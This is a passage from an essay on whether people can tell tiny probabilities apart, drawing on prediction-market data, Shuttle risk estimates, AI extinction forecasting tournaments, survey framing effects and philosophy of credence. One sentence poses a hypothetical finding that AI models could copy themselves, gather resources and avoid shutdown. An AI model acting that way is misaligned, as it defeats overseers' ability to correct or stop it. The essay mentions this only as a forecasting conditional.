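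The bias is large on Kalshi, an American exchange. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) analysed more than 300,000 prices from 46,282 pairs of yes and no contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent of their money on average, while buyers above 50 cents made a small profit.

Trading costs explain some of this. Kalshi charged a fee to traders who accepted someone else's offer. For 100 contracts at 5 cents, the fee was 34 cents on a $5 stake, or about 7 percent, which can't account for a 60 percent loss. Traders who posted their own offers paid no fee and still lost money on cheap contracts, though less. The exchange's minimum price may matter more. Contracts trade only in whole cents, so a contract on an event with a 0.1 percent chance costs at least ten times its fair price. Like the survey scales that stop at 1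 percent, the market's prices can't express smaller probabilities.

Bürgi and colleagues also built a model of the market in which traders disagree about the chances. It matched the observed losses only if average beliefs were 6 to 12 percent of the way from the true chance to 50 percent. They call this bias modest, and it is for most prices, but near zero it makes average beliefs about chances of 1 and 0.1 percent nearly the same, like the pull towards 50 percent in Enke and Graeber's model. That result is shaky for such small chances because it comes from a formula fitted to price bands 10 cents wide.

 

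The model also assumes that traders care only about expected profit. A trader who knows the odds but enjoys a small chance of a big win would therefore appear to misjudge them.

*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) tests whether racetrack bettors bet too heavily on longshots because they misjudge the chances or because they like long odds. Either explanation can account for bets on single winners, but they predict different behaviour on compound bets, such as naming the first two horses in the right order. A bettor who misjudges chances can go wrong at each step, whereas one who likes long odds responds to the overall chance and the payout. The data on compound bets fit the misjudgment explanation better.

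*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), a much larger study, reports more mixed results from 588 million trades on Polymarket, another exchange. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19 percent of the money spent on them, though the margin of error was wide enough to include a small gain. Counting every contract equally reduced the loss to 6 percent. Grouping related contracts, such as those on all the candidates in one election, and counting each group equally turned the loss into a 4 percent gain. Hundreds of thousands of contracts can evidently contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Sports contracts showed no consistent bias.

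Trading costs mattered here too. With each contract weighted equally, buyers who accepted a seller's price for a longshot lost 31 percent, while those who named their own price and waited lost 3.5 percent. There was less evidence that a taste for long odds explained the losses. The 10 percent of accounts with the strongest habit of buying longshots lost 22 percent on them, compared with 20 percent for other accounts. This is evidence against the idea that a small group of thrill-seekers drives the losses, but not against a mild taste for long odds that most buyers share.

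In the same data, contracts bought for less than 10 cents cost 1.17 cents on average, and about 0.94 percent of them paid out. With contracts counted equally, the gap between price and payout rate was at most about half a percentage point anywhere below 10 cents. A price of 8 cents on Polymarket therefore indicates a much higher probability than a price of 1 cent. But half a point is half the price of a 1-cent contract, so an error too small to notice at 50 cents can lose a buyer a large share of her stake.

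The same low price can also correspond to different probabilities in different markets. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) fitted straight lines in log-odds to 353 million trades on both exchanges, leaving out prices below 5 cents. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 percent, and one below 1 means they are too extreme. The slope was 1.83 for political contracts on Kalshi between a week and a month before they closed, and 0.69 for weather contracts in their last hour. Going by the slopes alone, a price of 10 cents corresponds to a chance of about 1.8 percent in the political market and 18 percent in the weather market.

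Prices were generally more compressed the further away the outcome was, which is discouraging for questions about the coming decades. Part of the reason is that betting against a contract ties up money until it expires. A trader who thinks a 1-cent contract is worthless can bet against it for 99 cents and earn a cent when it expires. If that takes ten years, she would earn more from a savings account, so she doesn't bet and the price stays too high.

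Market prices combine the views of many people, some of whom use models, and the traders with the most money influence prices the most. So a market that separates 8 percent from 1 percent shows that the information exists, but it doesn't show that any one trader can feel the difference.

### The Space Shuttle's two failure rates

A short track record can be enough to decide between estimates of a small probability when they differ widely. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one.

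The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last could hardly have shown whether the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, or 1 in 100,000, as managers did. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79 percent at the higher risk and almost 100 percent at the lower. The record therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of about 1.27, or one deciban, which Turing's colleagues thought was about the smallest amount of evidence a person could notice. The loss of the 25th flight then favoured the engineers' estimate by a factor of 1,000.

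NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39 percent. At 1 in 1,000 it would have been 0.8 percent, and at 1 in 100,000, less than one in a million. The record fits any constant risk from about 0.2 to 5 percent per flight, so it rules out the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 but doesn't distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 50.

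Feynman also cited a safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Allowing for the mistakes of early designs brought this to about 1 in 50, and special care might bring it below 1 in 100. The engineers' estimates therefore don't show that they had a finer feeling for risk, because they had a reference class, which forecasters of AI catastrophe lack. The managers' figure may not have reflected a feeling either. Feynman suggested that they might have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or might sincerely have believed the figure.

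### A surprise at the mathematics olympiad

Forecasts about AI now have a small track record. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity and many shorter-term developments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that have since been settled. One was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6 percent.

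This favours the experts' estimate of 8.6 percent over the other group's 2.3 percent by a factor of about 3.7, the ratio between them. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now be about 79 percent confident in the experts' number, if those are the only options, but the true chance could have been far above both. Neither group is proven wrong, because events with a 2.3 percent chance happen about once in 43 times, and anyone who makes dozens of such forecasts should expect a surprise sooner or later.

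The superforecasters also did worse than the experts on three other questions, about how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. They gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent, while the experts gave them 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have missed all four. The strength of the evidence therefore lies somewhere between 3.7 to 1, the ratio for the first question alone, and 65 to 1. This evidence is about the pace of AI progress rather than catastrophe.

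Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat the simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that then didn't happen. This is unsurprising, because when an event has a 1 percent chance, someone who says 0 percent has a Brier score only 0.0001 worse on average than someone who says 1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute also found practically no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks such as extinction, so the record so far can't show whose long-term estimates to trust.

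### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme events

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, thinks such tournaments are the wrong way to assess extreme risks. In 2022 he and two co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" that passed off sports-like contests as suited to that purpose. Tetlock and colleagues replied that they had only aimed to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have answers. They conceded that their methods should improve probability judgments less as events become rarer, with the benefit falling towards zero. They added that nobody knows how rare an event has to be before the methods stop helping.

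Taleb's main objection is about size. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, distinguish the probability P(K) that a loss exceeds some threshold K from the expected loss beyond that threshold, which is

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

A yes-or-no forecast supplies only P(K). Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a war that kills more than a million people. The first term is then 10,000 expected deaths, and the second depends on how quickly the probability falls for larger wars. If the chance of exceeding x deaths is proportional to x^−1.5, the second term adds 20,000. If the exponent is −1.1, it adds 100,000. A forecaster can get the 1 percent exactly right without knowing the exponent. Taleb and colleagues estimate that the real exponents for wars and pandemics are closer to zero than −1, which makes the expected loss in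 the formula infinite.

Scoring rules have a related limit. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier and log scores, give the best average score to an honest and correct forecast. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) notes that when people forecast a range of possible values, such as rainfall, no proper scoring rule can reliably expose a forecast that is wrong only about the extremes. It shows that combining several rules doesn't help. The paper instead checks separately how often the outcome passes a high threshold and by how much. This works for European rainfall because there are many storms to count.

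The objection about size is strong for a loosely defined "AI catastrophe", which could mean a thousand deaths or several billion. It is much weaker for human extinction. Deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, so a yes-or-no question leaves little about the death toll to estimate. Small probabilities are still hard to check.

Tetlock and colleagues argue convincingly that we can't do without such probabilities. Anyone who wants precautions against extreme risks has to decide which risks to take seriously, or else every frightening story would be enough to block a technology. That decision depends on some judgment of probability, even if nobody states it. Taleb and colleagues question the practical value of refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent, and that change probably would matter very little. Tetlock and colleagues ask instead what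 a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if warnings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1 to 10 percent, which is a much more important difference.

In an illustration based roughly on tournament results, Tetlock and colleagues assume that superforecasters and ordinary forecasters both catch half of all real threats, but that superforecasters raise false alarms 16 percent of the time when there is no threat, compared with 31 percent for ordinary forecasters. A superforecaster's alarm would then multiply the odds of a threat by about three, and an ordinary forecaster's by 1.6. The superforecaster's alarm would raise a 1 percent risk to about 3 percent and a 0.1 percent risk to about 0.3 percent, so two people who started with those estimates would still disagree by almost a factor of ten.

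## How the wording of the question changes estimates of AI extinction risk

The best-known test of whether people give consistent estimates of extinction risk came out of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. This was the tournament in which superforecasters underestimated AI's chances at the mathematics olympiad, though its main subject was extinction.

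From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts privately estimated the chances of various disasters, then debated their estimates in teams and revised them. The organisers couldn't pay anyone for being right about the year 2100, so they offered bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' estimates. A few months earlier, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes.

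By the end of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports medians of 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts.

How much the two groups converged on AI depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the groups' private estimates had started at 0.5 and 6 percent, so the gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The ratio between the estimates fell only from 12 to 8, and he thinks anyone who cares about ratios should see little convergence.

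Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Leaving out people who answered zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The AI experts' estimates for 2100 were closer together, with 27 of the 29 experts giving at least roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance. Their estimates for 2030 were much lower and more spread out, with the highest about 10 billion times the lowest. We would expect this wider spread if people have no shared sense of what a one-in-a-million chance is like, although the experts may also have disagreed more about whether extinction could come so soon.

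### Two answers from the same people

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a post Williams co-wrote with the institute. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5 percent for extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger at first wondered what the institute had learned by asking the specialists.

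In a follow-up survey, researchers showed people from the same sample ten reference events with known probabilities. The chance of a coin landing tails was 1 in 2, of dying from lightning in one's lifetime 1 in 300,000, and of a random newborn becoming US president 1 in 10 million. People then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Who answered, and how | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
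|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" with reference events | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The change in wording lowered the median estimate of AI extinction risk by a factor of 600,000. The $300 billion precaution in the earlier example would be worth $2 trillion under the first estimate and about $3 million under the second. In Turing's units, the two estimates are about 58 decibans apart, and I. J. Good thought that people could notice a difference of one deciban.

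However, people switched from percentages to "1 in X" and saw the reference events at the same time, so the survey can't show which change mattered more. They were also answering for a second time, and may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that the researchers thought their first answers were too high.

A cleaner experiment would vary the format and the examples separately. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement proposed showing one group rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for lightning, and another group common events as "1 in X" figures, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If estimates fell sharply in the first group but not the second, the examples would be the cause.

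Research suggests that the format of a probability has some effect of its own. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a "5 percent" chance as less likely or risky than a "1 in 20" chance. If "1 in X" figures feel more alarming, people would pick a smaller chance to express the same feeling of risk, so the new format should have lowered the estimates. It seems unlikely to have lowered them 600,000-fold by itself. The paper recommends frequencies for chances below 1 percent, where percentages need decimals, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. The list of reference events required people to make that comparison, and about a third of respondents in the air-bag surveys couldn't do it reliably.

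### What people may have meant

The percentage answers may have been far too high. Karger thinks most people don't know how to think about chances of one in a million, one in 10,000 or even 1 percent, because few things that happen on a normal day are that rare. His example is Lina Khan, who was chair of the US Federal Trade Commission when she was asked about extinction by AI on a New York Times podcast. She described herself as an optimist and, in Karger's paraphrase, put the chance at "maybe like 15%". Someone who wants a number that sounds low could easily choose 15, 5 or 1 percent, and would go no lower out of a habit of rounding.

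Asking for percentages didn't always prevent tiny answers, though. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001 percent, 2,000 times lower than their median for 2100. Their estimates for extinction by nuclear war depended much less on the date, with medians of 1 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100.

The reference events may also have pulled the later answers down through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. To test for this, the researchers went back to the public with a list without the lowest reference events, and several people then chose the lowest remaining number. This is good evidence that the list influenced some answers, but it doesn't show how much of the 600,000-fold drop came from the list, because Karger mentioned only "several" people and gave no new median.

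Karger also suggested that these people may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low. On this reading, the graduates thought AI extinction "very unlikely" however the question was worded, and chose a number that looked small in the format they were given. 2% looks small among percentages, but on a list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents, odds have to be one in millions to look small.

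This explains the follow-up better than ordinary anchoring does, because people drawn towards the numbers they see have no reason to pick the lowest. It also fits fuzzy-trace theory, because people who remember only a gist have to make up a number. Surveys with verbal answer options offer some support. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked members of the public in 2023 how likely AI was to cause extinction within 50 years, 46 percent chose "not at all likely", the lowest option available.

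If about half of the public gives the lowest answer on any scale, the medians may exaggerate how many people changed their answers. Suppose 45 people out of 100 consider AI extinction practically impossible and always answer 1 in 30 million, while the other 55 answer 2 percent. The median is then 2 percent. If ten of those 55 switch to the lower answer, the median drops 600,000-fold, to 1 in 30 million, although 90 people gave the same answer both times. The real answers were surely messier than in this example.

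The ratio between the two kinds of extinction barely changed: people rated extinction from any cause 2.5 times as likely as extinction by AI when answering in percentages, and twice as likely in the "1 in X" format. Similarly, in the study of causes of death, changing the known death toll that people were told raised or lowered their estimates but left the order almost intact. The order is weaker evidence here, because anyone can work out that extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from one cause.

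These results don't show which answer is closer to the truth, and it seems hard to treat either 2 percent or 1 in 30 million as the public's credence. Researchers could learn more by asking people what they want done about the risk. Karger thinks people's policy views might hardly change between question formats, in which case the numbers would be a poor guide to what they believe. If people who had just answered 1 in 30 million also stopped supporting any spending on AI safety, it would seem more likely that they had changed their minds.

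### A guess about bee stings

Reference events can improve an estimate as well as distort it. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a given American would die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed lower than one in a million. He told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she reasoned that fatal allergies were probably more common than lightning deaths these days. She then raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000.

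One comparison had cut her error from a factor of more than 20 to a factor of 1.4. It also raised her estimate, whereas the reference events in the extinction survey lowered people's estimates. Karger said that one success didn't show that reference events help on average. Another person might have known less about allergies or thought lightning was more dangerous than stings.

Rodriguez could use the reference event because she knew something about both ways of dying. A graduate judging whether AI extinction is more likely than a given newborn becoming president has much less knowledge to draw on. In the extinction survey, unlike the chemical-plant studies, people also had to place the risk among familiar ones themselves, and many may have decided that extinction sounds rarer than anything on the list.

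Karger argues that lightning and AI extinction are more alike than they seem, since Rodriguez knew neither probability before he asked. This makes lightning a useful test of how people estimate small probabilities. Researchers can find out which question format gives the best estimates of known risks and then use it to ask about extinction. The last step is weak because a format might work well for lightning by helping people recall half-remembered facts, and nobody has such facts about AI extinction.

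### Whether experts would do the same

The public's answers suggest that wording may also have affected the tournament's estimates, since the graduates had given much the same percentages as the specialists. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement, replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views about these risks and superforecasters are more fluent in probability than educated members of the public. This is plausible, but Karger confirmed in 2024 that the institute had still not tested it.

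Another commenter pointed out that superforecasters' estimates could fall a thousandfold and experts' ten-thousandfold and still have changed far less than the public's. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent would then become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3 percent about 1 in 330,000, putting the experts' estimate below the superforecasters'.

The tournament's background material on AI also showed participants seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 percent. Experts whose final estimate was 3 percent may have been persuaded by the same evidence as the people on that list, or they may have felt they needed a special reason to go far below 5 percent. One participant suspected that many people treated a 10 percent estimate in the material as the extreme position and didn't want to go above it.

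*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes how the institute planned to test whether good forecasters can tell tiny probabilities apart. Researchers would check whether forecasters contradict themselves, ask them about simulated worlds in which the true probability is known, and have them compare a risk with a familiar one, such as that of a lightning strike. Karger said in 2024 that in an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, some formats were already producing more accurate forecasts of low probabilities than others. The experiment had reached only a few hundred people, and he didn't know whether the result would hold up.

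Morris also explains why the answer matters for policy. Some defenders of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't reliably separate 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent, governments should treat the lower estimate of a catastrophe as if it were the higher one. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post, replied that he thinks people are much more likely to say 0.001 percent when they mean 0.000001 percent than the reverse, because they so rarely think about events that improbable. He may be right about percentages, but the graduates' answers don't support this for the "1 in X" format, where people can add zeros freely.

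The tournament counted humanity as extinct if its population fell to 5,000, a loss of 99.99994 percent. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, guessed that many forecasters were instead imagining losses of 99 to 99.99 percent, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive. If so, they could have judged the probability of those losses accurately and still overestimated the probability of extinction. He suggested asking about several intermediate population losses.

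The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a wave in which panel members, superforecasters and members of the public made forecasts about catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of humanity, including those directly caused by AI. The institute's researchers have also built tests of framing into the panel. Testing framing on experts should be more informative than another survey of the public, because the experts' numbers are the ones that get repeated. For example, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of AI extinction risk as near 3 percent but omits the superforecasters' much lower figure.

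### Three wordings for AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers did vary its wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each person who was asked about extinction saw one of three questions:

| Event | People answering | Median | Mean |
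|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Researchers gave extinction from losing control of advanced AI a higher mean probability than extinction from AI advances in general, and twice the median. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and a smaller survey in 2022 had found the same pattern. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

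The doubled median exaggerates the difference. People round their answers to 5% and 10%, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from one to the other. The means rose by only a fifth.

Grace and colleagues also asked participants to divide 100 percent among possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. Participants gave the extremely bad outcomes a mean of 9 percent, compared with 14 to 19 percent in the direct questions, even though they were told to assume that such AI would exist, which should have raised the estimate if anything. Partition dependence predicts this lower mean, since the list offered several outcomes and the direct questions offered only extinction or no extinction. But the median was 5 percent, the same as for two of the direct questions, so the typical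 researcher's answer hardly depended on the question's structure.

These effects are tiny compared with the public's 600,000-fold drop, but every version asked for percentages and none supplied reference events, so the survey didn't test the change that had lowered the public's estimates. Framing did affect the researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. They put a 50 percent chance 17 years away when asked for a date, but 34 years away when asked for probabilities by fixed dates.

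Grace and colleagues think a similar format effect might affect their participants to some degree, though expertise and quantitative training could reduce it. They conclude that further examples of rare risks would be unlikely to lower the estimates radically, because participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. That argument is weak, since people who worry about AI have more reason to think about its risks, and thinking about AI for years is very different from seeing one's estimate next to the odds of being killed by lightning.

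### A scale whose lowest answer is "under 5%"

A survey in March 2026 gave people even less room to distinguish probabilities near zero. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. They used the question from Grace and colleagues but added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People answered by choosing one of seven bins.

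The lowest bin was "Under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible". Respondents who put the probability at 1 percent, 0.1 percent or 1 in 30 million all had to choose it, and the analysis counted each of them as 2.5 percent.

The bins may also have influenced people who weren't near the bottom. The middle of the seven bins ran from 40 to 60 percent, so a person who had no idea and picked it was recorded at 50 percent. The median before the talk was also 50 percent among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match with a second survey afterwards. AI researchers who had typed their own numbers gave a median of 5 percent. The bins are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the people surveyed at the talk had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and the added instruction and more than two years of AI progress probably raised their estimates too.

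Spacing the bins by factors of ten would separate the small probabilities, but the scale still wouldn't be neutral. If seven bins ran from "under 1 in a million" to "over 10 percent", the middle one would cover chances between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and someone with no idea of the probability might choose that bin instead.

The audience's estimates also moved quickly. After about an hour of talk, conversation and questions, the median rose from the 40–60 percent bin to the 60–80 percent bin. Of the 35 people who changed bins, 29 moved up. Confidence in the estimates rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. They may well have been, since some of them had heard new arguments. But people can become more confident in a number without getting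 better at distinguishing it from nearby numbers, and the survey measured only their confidence, not that ability.

Bins this wide could matter for regulation. The IDM article notes that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. On the Harvard scale, that threshold falls in the second bin, from 5 to 20 percent, so a regulator couldn't tell whether someone who chose that bin put the risk above or below the threshold.

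### A 250-fold gap that survived months of discussion

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 22 people in two groups chosen for their opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent.

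The size of that gap doesn't prove the groups had different beliefs, because the public's answers shifted much further when the question changed. But both groups answered the same question in the same format, and their long discussions barely narrowed the gap. Karger rejects the explanation that the groups failed to engage with each other, because by the end they largely understood each other's arguments.

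The numbers could still mislead if some people habitually use larger numbers than others for the same feeling. In the tournament, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, which could come from such a habit or from a real belief that the world is fragile. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. This counts against the habit, which ought to affect both. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no embarrassing result is due soon. In that case the gap would reflect beliefs that people hold for partly bad reasons, which is a different problem from poor resolution.

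The groups' other answers also suggest a real disagreement, much of it about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in at least 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90 percent chance and the concerned group 88 percent. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, to a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years. These outcomes included extinction and a fall of at least half in the human population.

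The sceptics were therefore willing to state large risks, but their two answers are hard to reconcile. If a 30 percent risk were spread evenly over 1,000 years, about 2.3 percentage points of it would fall before 2100, which is 23 times the 0.1 percent they gave. Some of the difference must come from the broader set of outcomes. For the rest to be consistent, they would have to believe that AI would be much more dangerous in later centuries than in the decades after it overtakes people at most work. Karger does describe timing as a main source of the disagreement, but the sceptics may also never have compared the two numbers.

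The gap between 25 and 0.1 percent therefore seems very unlikely to come mainly from an inability to tell probabilities apart. The groups could plainly distinguish "one in four" from "very unlikely", and they had reasons for choosing one over the other. It is harder to say whether the sceptics could distinguish 0.1 percent from 0.01 or 1 percent, because most of their arguments would support any of the three.

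The one exception was a finding that the sceptics said in advance would raise their estimate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The institute had asked both groups how they would react if, by 2030, an independent evaluator such as METR concluded that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this only about a 1 percent chance of happening, so their answers imply a risk of about 0.09 percent if it doesn't. They may have worked out that such a finding would make catastrophe about ten times as likely, or they may have felt that it would make things noticeably worse and moved to the next round number. Asking them again in the "1 in X" format, with the lightning and newborn-president comparisons included, would help to show which.

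## Arguments about credences finer than any feeling

A sceptic who says 0.1 percent may feel just as she would if she had said 1 percent. It is tempting to conclude that there is no truth about which of the two she believes. The argument for this has two premises:

1. A person's credence in a claim is how confident she feels about it.
2. A 1 percent chance and a 0.1 percent chance feel the same to her.

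If both are true and she has only the feeling to go by, no fact makes her credence 1 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

The evidence for premise 2, such as the extreme-odds study and the signs of discrete confidence levels, mostly shows that people fail to notice or use such differences. But the argument succeeds only if the two feelings are identical, which is a stronger claim than that she can't tell them apart.

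### Feelings that differ without anyone noticing

People are often unsure what they feel. *Introspection and Belief*, a philosophy paper, gives the examples of a tingling that could be pain or itchy clothes, and a mood before a meeting that could be anxiety or excitement. Someone who can't tell these apart could easily mistake two slightly different levels of confidence for the same level.

Some theories of introspection leave less room for such mistakes. According to *A Simple Theory of Introspection*, people are always in a position to know about the mental states that determine what they have justification to believe. If felt confidence is one of these states, a person could in principle detect any difference in it that matters. Dogramaci describes a related view, on which believing one claim more strongly than another partly consists in being disposed to notice that you do. On that view,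 a difference that a person would never notice, however carefully she compared, is not a difference in belief. She could still overlook a difference that she would have noticed with more care.

A chain of small steps gives a better reason to think that feelings can differ unnoticed. The chain starts at a 0.1 percent chance, and each step multiplies the odds by 1.26, or one deciban. Ten steps lead to about 1 percent and thirty to about 50 percent. Suppose a person can't tell any chance in the chain from the next one. At least two neighbouring chances must still feel different to her, because otherwise every chance in the chain would feel the same, and a coin toss would feel like a 1-in-1,000 chance, which it obviously doesn't. Philosophers say that indiscriminability is not transitive, meaning that a person may be unable to tell A from B or B from C and still be able to tell A from C.

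The philosopher Timothy Williamson is known for an argument of this kind. A person feels freezing at dawn and hot by noon, but warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one moment to the next. Williamson concludes that at some point she feels cold without being in a position to know it. If the same is true of confidence, the simple theory is wrong about it.

The chain doesn't show where the feelings differ, though. All the change in feeling could come between 5 and 50 percent, and every credence below 1 percent could feel the same. And if felt confidence has only a few levels, the chain contains a few abrupt jumps. She might well notice those, in which case the argument can't assume that she notices no difference between adjacent steps.

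Where it does work, it also suggests a way to recover some of the lost difference. Suppose she notices a difference only when one chance is at least 20 times another. She can't tell 0.1 percent from 1 percent, or 1 percent from 10 percent, but she can tell 0.1 percent from 10 percent. If AI catastrophe feels clearly less likely to her than something she knows has a 10 percent chance, her feeling corresponds to less than 0.5 percent. If the two feel about equally likely, it corresponds to more than 0.5 percent. So by comparing each with a third event, she can distinguish two chances that she can't distinguish directly. In practice her threshold would vary from one occasion to the next, and she would need several comparisons.

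### When the feeling fixes only a range

Perhaps the feeling determines only an imprecise credence, which is a set or range of probabilities instead of a single value. Many philosophers allow for such credences. Dogramaci, who calls them "mushy", remarks that outside a casino nobody can honestly report exact numbers for most of their degrees of belief. Good went further and held that probabilities with upper and lower values are more fundamental than exact ones, although he often used exact ones for simplicity.

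On this view, the sceptic's credence might be the whole range from 0.1 to 1 percent. That range is still a fact about her, and it rules out 10 percent. I find this the most natural reading of a gut estimate, but it makes decisions harder.

The range does not settle whether the $300 billion precaution in the earlier example is worth its cost. The precaution breaks even at a risk of 0.3 percent, so it is worthwhile at the top of the range but not at the bottom. It passes comfortably at the ordinary midpoint of 0.55 percent, but only just at the logarithmic midpoint of 0.32 percent.

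New evidence doesn't narrow the range much either. A finding that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming would move the ends of the range to about 1 and 9 percent, which are still roughly a factor of ten apart. The ends are also hard to set, because a feeling too coarse to distinguish 0.3 from 0.5 percent is unlikely to distinguish a range that starts at 0.1 percent from one that starts at 0.08.

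### Credences that come from arithmetic

A simpler objection to Premise 1 is that people hold many credences they never felt. One ticket in a lottery of 25,000 tickets has a 0.00004 chance of winning, and one in a lottery of 12,500 has a 0.00008 chance. Someone can know this, and pay twice as much for the better ticket, while feeling the same about both.

In an online exchange about forecasting, one participant doubted that people trained on a platform that takes forecasts in steps of 1 percent could tell a 0.00004 chance from a 0.00008 chance, and thought that nobody knew how to train them to. Another replied that some people in some situations definitely could, by building a rough model, and gave lotteries as the trivial case. A sceptic replied that extreme outcomes mostly come from things the modeller never thought of. The defender of models answered that surprises fall into a few types,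 such as a misunderstood question or a major outside event, and that forecasters could collect data on how often each type occurs.

That seems right for questions people ask repeatedly, such as how long a report will take to write. There are no such data for a one-off catastrophe, so the sceptical reply is much stronger there. But the exchange shows that someone with a good model can tell tiny probabilities apart without much difficulty, whatever she feels.

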